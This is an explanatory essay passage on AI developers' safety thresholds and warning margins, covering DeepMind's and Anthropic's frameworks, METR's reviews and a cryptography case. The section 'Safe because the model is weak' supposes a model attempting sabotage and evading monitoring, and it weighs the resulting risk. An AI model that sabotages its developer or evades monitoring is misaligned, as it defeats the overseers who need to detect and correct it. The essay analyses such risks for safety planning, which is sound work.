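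Google DeepMind came closest to the margin calculation in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024. It planned "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold low enough to leave a buffer until the next round of tests. It aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in methods, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. An interval measured in effective compute becomes shorter in calendar time when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold increase takes about ten months. If the pace doubles on a logarithmic scale, to 81-fold a year, it takes about five.

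Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover different levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research. The company has not set a separate warning level for automated research, but notes that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible. It publishes risk reports every three to six months. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it also promises a separate analysis within 30 days.

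Anthropic's response at each threshold is less binding than it used to be. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause. The company now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It does promise to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

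### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because a forecast can trigger it. The threshold is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Another way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate, so that one year brings as much as two years did before. In that case, AI must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

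In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold, which METR calls an early-warning threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the judgement was close. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". After reading METR's later assessment of progress up to October, Cotra thought the company had crossed the threshold by that month.

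No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Mowshowitz reports that METR's overall estimate of the acceleration, made with more recent data, ranged from about 1.3 to 3. When the measure is this noisy, a company that waits until it is sure it has crossed the threshold will probably act late.

Anthropic had trouble seeing the change in time. In its share prospectus of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, dated 9 November, it said that this model had probably not met the threshold by itself.

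A trigger based on forecasts lets a company respond before a faster trend shows up in finished models, but outsiders can hardly check it. As Zinner points out, Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them.

The evidence was also thin earlier in the year. Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so its February risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, and it chose to write reports on sabotage risk before any model had crossed it. Writing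 these reports early is a sensible substitute for a margin when test scores can't provide one.

#### Safe because the model is weak

In a second METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the risk that a model might pursue aims its developer did not intend and cause a catastrophe. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal report.

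The reason a risk is low matters because a jump could remove it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model attempts serious sabotage, a 50% chance that monitoring misses the attempt, and a 1% chance that the model can do lasting damage. The overall risk is 1 in 4,000. If a jump raises the chance that the model can do lasting damage to 50%, the overall risk rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 80.

Now suppose the model was already 50% likely to be able to do lasting damage, but monitoring missed only 1% of attempts. The risk is again 1 in 4,000, but an increase in the model's ability to do damage can at most double it. (A jump that also helped the model evade monitoring would be worse.) Two developers could therefore report the same low risk today but need very different margins. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with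 scale".

### False alarms and late ones

A wide margin costs money when no jump comes. With growth of 14 points a year, a warning set 15 points below the threshold comes 13 months before the threshold is reached. Finding out that the warning level has been crossed and installing safeguards takes at most six months, so the safeguards are ready at least seven months early. If they cost the company $100 million a month in lost sales, the jump allowance costs about $700 million.

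For a catastrophe causing $10 billion in damage, the bottom of Karnofsky's range, this cost is worth paying if the allowance lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than 7 percentage points. For $100 billion in damage, the reduction only has to exceed 0.7 points. These figures ignore the benefits that users lose while a model is restricted, which can include better defences against attackers. They also ignore that the developer loses the sales while most of the damage would fall on other people. A developer that considers only its own costs will therefore choose too small a margin.

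Companies can make false alarms less disruptive by requiring only that staff build and test safeguards when a model reaches the warning level. A false alarm then wastes some staff time but does not delay a release. The more disruptive steps can wait for the threshold itself, or for evidence of a jump. The harm from a late alarm is harder to limit, because a company can't take back a model that thieves have copied, whereas it can still release a delayed model later.

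Repeated false alarms may also lead a company to change its threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to modify a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research between its last two risk reports. A company may have good reasons for such a change, since early thresholds are often badly worded, but outsiders can judge those reasons more easily if the company publishes them before a model is near the threshold.

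### Preparing without prediction

Thresholds work only for abilities that someone has named. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan emphasise the need for institutional reform and societal resilience instead. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think changes in people and organisations will do more to determine the pace of its effects. They call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

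Resilience doesn't require forecasting which model will do what. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is better protected against a criminal, an AI agent and an ordinary software failure. Like a plan chosen through robust decision making, resilience works tolerably well in many futures. But it takes years to build and depends on having time to adapt. It also helps much less with harms that leave little chance of recovery, so developers of very capable models still need thresholds.

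Cryptography provides a recent test. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public.

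A replacement was already available, because American officials had adopted new encryption standards to resist quantum computers, which may one day break older methods. The weaknesses do not affect these post-quantum standards, so organisations could respond by speeding up a switch that many had already begun. Anthropic and OpenAI brought theirs forward to the first half of 2027. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

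The preparation was useful whether or not anyone had predicted that AI would find these weaknesses. Years of earlier work had reduced the margin needed by shortening the time it takes to install safeguards, but two wealthy technology companies still expect to need up to seven months, and most organisations will be slower. Switching encryption also can't protect messages that an eavesdropper recorded before the switch.

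The outcome also involved some luck. A different threat had already justified the cost of the new standards, and the companies that found the weaknesses chose to warn the government. A jump could threaten the new standards too. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by one of its models, on mathematical problems related to those behind the standards. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break the standards, but it expects the attack to improve. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. Organisations that make their encryption easy to replace during the move will be better prepared if they have to change it again.
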